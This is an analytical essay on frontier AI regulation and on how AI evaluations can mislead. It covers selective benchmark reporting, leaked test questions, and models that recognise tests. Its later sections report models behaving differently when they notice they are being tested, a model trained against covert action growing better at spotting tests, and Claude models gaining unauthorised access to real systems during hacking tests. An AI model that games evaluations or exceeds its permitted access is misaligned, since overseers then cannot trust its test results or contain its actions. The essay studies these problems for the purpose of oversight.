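| Pass mark | Provider sets and justifies it | Developer sets it | None published | Set by the standard |
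| Tester | Provider and usually outside evaluators | Developer; yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Government agencies | Provider or a third party |
| After release | Incident reports; the AI Office can test | Incident reports | No published procedure | Monitoring; new assessment after major updates |

### Principles now, rules later

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett and four colleagues, makes the fullest argument for starting with principles, as Europe and the states have. A principle might be that frontier AI should be safe and secure, while a rule might name the protocol for testing dangerous abilities. The paper recommends starting with closely overseen principles and adding rules later, while the government urgently builds its own expertise.

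They base this on seven assumptions and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators are assumed to have limited expertise and information, but to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

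The argument for letting developers choose their own tests depends mostly on the claim that judging tests is easier than prescribing them, and experience in banking makes that doubtful. German supervisors approved banks' internal models one portfolio at a time, and the approved models still underestimated defaults. The FDA judges companies' own trials fairly well, but it has statisticians, the raw data and the power to refuse approval. An AI regulator without these would have to trust what the developer told it.

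The American state laws follow only the first part of the advice, imposing broad duties without creating a regulator that closely oversees how developers meet them. Schuett and his colleagues' argument therefore supports the EU's approach better than the states', provided the AI Office has enough experts and uses its powers.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

Another proposal, from Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), is to require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. This would make it clearer what a regulator has to judge. Developers assume, for example, that they have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

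Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a set of virology questions, below the developer's own threshold of 50%. Under this rule, the developer would have to explain why the questions reflect what a person making a pathogen would need to know, and why better prompts or extra training could not raise the score to 50%.

A regulator can require developers to write down their assumptions much more easily than it can judge whether their reasons are good. The requirement would still help a weak regulator, because rivals and academics could challenge published assumptions, and a later incident might disprove one. Declared trial plans gave the FDA a similar advantage over medical journals, since the agency could compare a company's plan with what it did.

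Barnett and Thiergart also want development to halt if tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. Applied strictly, their rule would stop much frontier development now, which probably explains why governments have shown more interest in the disclosure part of their proposal.

### Hiring the expertise

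Governments that lack experts could let private bodies supply them. Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators could pay higher salaries than governments can, and the state would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not achieve the required outcomes.

The state would need less technical knowledge, but it would still have to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. Officials can do this for frequent harms such as fraud by counting cases. For a catastrophe that may never happen, a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years. Developers would also tend to choose the lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The scheme therefore needs a pass mark that the state can check, and governments have found this the hardest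 part to write.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a narrower role for outsiders. Auditors with secure access to a company's confidential information would verify its claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. It argues that publishing more information cannot replace auditing, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

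An audit of this kind depends less on the regulator's expertise than the other proposals do. To check whether a company ran a test on the real model and got the result it reported, an auditor needs access more than scientific agreement. Judging whether the test was the right one is harder, because there is no standard to compare it with. The Illinois audit concentrates on the first task, and would be more useful if the law also allowed auditors to say that a framework was inadequate.

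### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the government to do more itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to slow down improvements in their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

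This plan demands the most of officials because it lets them block training runs. They would have to predict that a run was dangerous before the model existed, then defend that decision against a company with billions of dollars at stake. The waiting period also requires a measure of how much stronger one model is than another. Resident evaluators might solve part of the problem, because they would learn how the company works and could warn officials early. But they would work every day with the people they were checking, so the government would have to rotate them.

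Congress has not moved quickly to adopt the plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Secret licensing

The federal arrangement has few defenders outside the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the order became voluntary in name only once other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls it an involuntary preapproval system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) compares the secret tests to a black box and says they violate the rule of law. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said the result would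 be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

A legal answer to the charge is that the administration could not have created a mandatory licence without a statute. Just Security makes this point and expects courts to stop any attempt. But the government did not need a licensing requirement to take Fable 5 away from the public, because it already had export controls. A company that could win in court a year later may still prefer to accept a two-week delay.

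This dispute is mostly about accountability, and more expertise would not settle it. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any developer does, so a government test makes more sense for that risk than for most others. In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that one president can decide alone and in secret, when the same administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. His later article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), adds that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

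### Who shaped the rules

The opposite charge is that the companies control the government. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic gets accused of this for supporting regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition is pushing companies towards recklessness, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

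A leading company gains if everyone slows down equally, because its rivals find it harder to catch up. But the proposed waiting period would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, which in November could well have been Anthropic. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the plan also covered small firms. The state laws that companies have accepted largely exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so they do little to keep newcomers out, unlike the truck limits Stigler described, which protected the railways.

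The companies' influence shows more clearly in what the rules leave out. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law follows California's approach and has no such ban. The federal review period fell from 90 days to 30 between two drafts. Both changes have other possible explanations. New York gained from matching California's rules, and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary otherwise scathing about the order, considers 30 days an improvement because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

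The companies do not always agree with one another. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, including its audits, while an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. In China, 23 of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others were mostly universities and state bodies. Because the subject is under political control, the companies probably did not decide which content was forbidden, but they may have had more say over the 90% pass mark.

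The White House's framework provides the best argument that large firms have an advantage. Trump's order told agencies to design it with AI developers. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know what it contains, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wants the text published. A smaller company cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. But the government can also punish the participating companies most easily, as Anthropic discovered in June.

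OpenAI has proposed a federal law that, as Khan explains, would write the three states' laws into federal law and bar states from passing their own, leaving later changes to the federal government. One national set of principles would be simpler for developers and would protect them from fifty conflicting tests. But if the principles later had to be replaced by specific rules, as Schuett and his colleagues expect, no state could go first, as California did when its law served as a model for Illinois.

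## AI evaluations in practice: selective results and models that recognise tests

Frontier AI laws leave most of the choice of tests to developers. Anthropic's decision about a new model in February 2026 shows how that can work in practice. The company had to judge whether the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate research and development, including building better AI models. A company with such a model might produce stronger ones faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low.

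In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, retraces Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6. Anthropic reasoned that a model cannot automate any kind of research if it cannot easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer showed the limits of its ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

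In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Suppose the other 15 people all said no, and that they were a random sample of the staff. If 18% of the staff thought the model could do the job, the chance that none of them was in the sample would still be

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05.

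People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR also said that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaces a single researcher.

The FDA holds a drug company to the trial plan it registered, so the company cannot switch to a staff survey if the trial gives an unfavourable result. Nothing held Anthropic to a plan. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of reports that the model had automated a field of research.

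### The public report and the private one

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including one it had not released. The section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, reads much like a safety case. It makes a chain of claims: the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

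METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to hold for long, since the next model will be more capable.

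Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and its feedback led only to small changes. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to rud.is (2026), a security blog, Anthropic admits in the public version that the monitoring does not cover all use of AI agents. It leaves out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That reason is sensible, but the omission would lead readers of the public version to trust the monitoring more than METR did.

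The second gap is harder to excuse. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

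In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen far more evidence this time, including scores of unreleased models and internal training data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

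The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on the method. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If a threshold is set at two, whoever chooses the assumption can decide whether the company has crossed it.

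### What companies test and disclose

Outsiders can find so much to criticise in Anthropic's testing because it discloses a lot, and other companies have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities such as helping bioterrorists. Some companies also reported their tests late. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that reports a model's tests (other companies call it a system card), about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model that summer. California's law has since made some disclosure compulsory, but it has not made the contents comparable across companies.

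Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. They report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" safety claims. Two companies could both pass an audit after testing different things.

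METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that a common assessment of several developers is possible. In the pilot it describes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside each company would go rogue. The pilot covered one kind of risk over four weeks, and the companies took part voluntarily.

### Twenty tries at a public ranking

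Using the same fixed test for everyone should make this kind of selection harder. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed how companies could get a better score without touching the procedure. A few of them knew that they could enter several versions of a model privately, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points over entering just one. On the ranking's scale, a lead of 50 points means winning

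1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 57%

of the votes against an equally good rival, where 50% would be fair. Most of the advantage comes early. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, a company that tests only two already gains about 15 points.

Some of that gain can be real, because a company that tries 20 versions and releases the best one may give its users a better chatbot. The rest comes from luck or from picking a version that suits the people who vote. Meta's case was worse, because the version that reached second place in the ranking was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when it was added.

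The ranking's operators replied that they had invited every company to submit more models, and that a company that tested less was not being treated unfairly. That defence works only if every company knew about the option, and according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* only a handful did. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but this does not affect the statistical point. The remedy is to make every attempt count, as the FDA does.

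### Questions that leak into training

A model can also score well on a fixed test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, if it saw the questions in training. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where published test questions often appear with their answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that they had not been shown during the test. When the researchers gave no credit for these leaked questions, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed. The leaks were present in base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and have not yet been turned into assistants. Anyone who builds on a public base model may therefore inherit the leak without knowing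 it.

Deleting test questions from the training data may not stop a model from learning the answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, partial solutions, online discussions and text written by other models can remain in the data and lead a model to the answer. A model with internet access may also look up the answer during the test, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies such leaks by the remedy that fails to stop them.

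Independent testers have the same problem. METR's best-known benchmark measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. The benchmark draws on a larger collection in which 64 tasks, about 34%, have public solutions, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes and METR acknowledges. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used.

Leaked test material can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test looks more dangerous, which errs on the side of caution. A model trained on descriptions of an honesty or obedience test may behave well in it for that reason alone.

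### Models that notice the test

A model can recognise a test it has never seen before. Tests tend to have tidy instructions, invented companies and convenient opportunities to misbehave, which are rare in real users' requests. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. The team collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than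 a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each company's series the newest model did best. Anthropic's scores went from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since replaced it several times, so current models may well do better. However, questions that worked well on one model could be almost useless on another. Every model also judged conversations written by Claude to be more realistic, which could change the ranking until the researchers corrected for it.

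This experiment shows what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider unprompted that they might be being tested. Developers look for that by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and by looking inside the network for patterns of activity that go with recognising a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures from Anthropic.

| What Anthropic looked for | Where | How often |
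|---|---|---|
| Written remarks about being tested | One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | About 9% of transcripts |
| Internal signs of recognition | SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs to fix | About 26% of problems |
| Internal signs of recognition | A test of destructive coding | 16% |
| Internal signs of recognition | Real conversations whose users had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

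Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognise tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

How much this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises it and on what it does then. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of situations, but never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 26% of the tests, they will show a rate of

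0.74 × 2% ≈ 1.5%,

which is wrong but still useful. If it recognises 80% of them, they will show 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate.

It is less clear whether real models behave better when they notice a test. The best experiments change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the test the same. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signs of recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect of similar interventions varied between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on what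 it does. These findings are compatible if what a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised. Nobody can yet give a general estimate of the effect, and at least one outside evaluator has refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### A defeat device that nobody designed

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test does what Volkswagen's emissions software did, though possibly without any engineer intending it. During training, a developer puts the model in thousands of artificial situations and rewards good behaviour. A model that behaves well everywhere earns the same reward as one that behaves well only in situations like these, so training cannot easily favour the first.

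Training can also make models better at recognising tests as a side effect. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained a model not to act covertly. Afterwards it acted covertly less often, but it was also better at recognising its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from it realising that it was being tested.

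Test recognition is harder to detect and punish in AI models than in cars. The English High Court's definition of a defeat device depends on the device's purpose, but a model may behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it. Investigators also have no line of code to look for. Drivers can check for cheating by testing a car on the road, but dangerous requests seldom come up in ordinary use of a model.

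A carmaker would change a car's behaviour in an exhaust test only to make it perform better, but a model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse, because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were online. The incidents show that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect its behaviour for better or worse, though they do not prove that these models would have behaved well had they known they were online.

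### Remedies and their costs

Keeping tests unpublished is the obvious way to stop questions leaking, and the November study of 20 benchmarks is good evidence that published tests can't be kept free of contamination. The Fed kept its stress-test models secret for a similar reason. But secrecy alone does little to stop models recognising tests, because a new test can still look like a test. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good. And using the questions can expose them, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see them in its logs. Test writers can at least use Li and colleagues' method to find which tests models recognise most easily, and rewrite those.

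Making tests more realistic directly addresses the problem of models recognising them, but it can hurt people. AISI used to leave internet access switched on in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. A safer option is to start from real conversations and have the tested model write the last reply, although Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced nine messages.

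Developers can also suppress a model's internal signs that it recognises a test and see how it behaves. Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. This is the closest equivalent to disabling the sensor in a defeat device. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders lack. The researchers also already knew about the behaviour they were looking for, and it is harder to find behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

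There is better evidence for outside testers than for most of these. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and established that the private risk report was less reassuring than the public one. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk team since October 2026, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analyses. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in November.

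Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges says that METR has too few people, that some of them have close friends at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. This is the strongest objection because it concerns METR's power rather than its staff's character. METR's ties have not stopped it from publishing findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but it can't make the company act on those findings.

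Monitoring models after release avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the uses are real. METR (2026) drew some confidence in Opus 4.6 from several weeks of public use without a major incident. Developers can also search records for what testers missed at the time. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for escapes from its hacking tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

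That search took a great deal of computing and came months after the damage. Running it on customers' conversations would also take away some of their privacy. And a month without incidents is weak evidence about a harm that might happen once in ten years, or about a model that a company uses only internally, where it can already be helping to build the next model.
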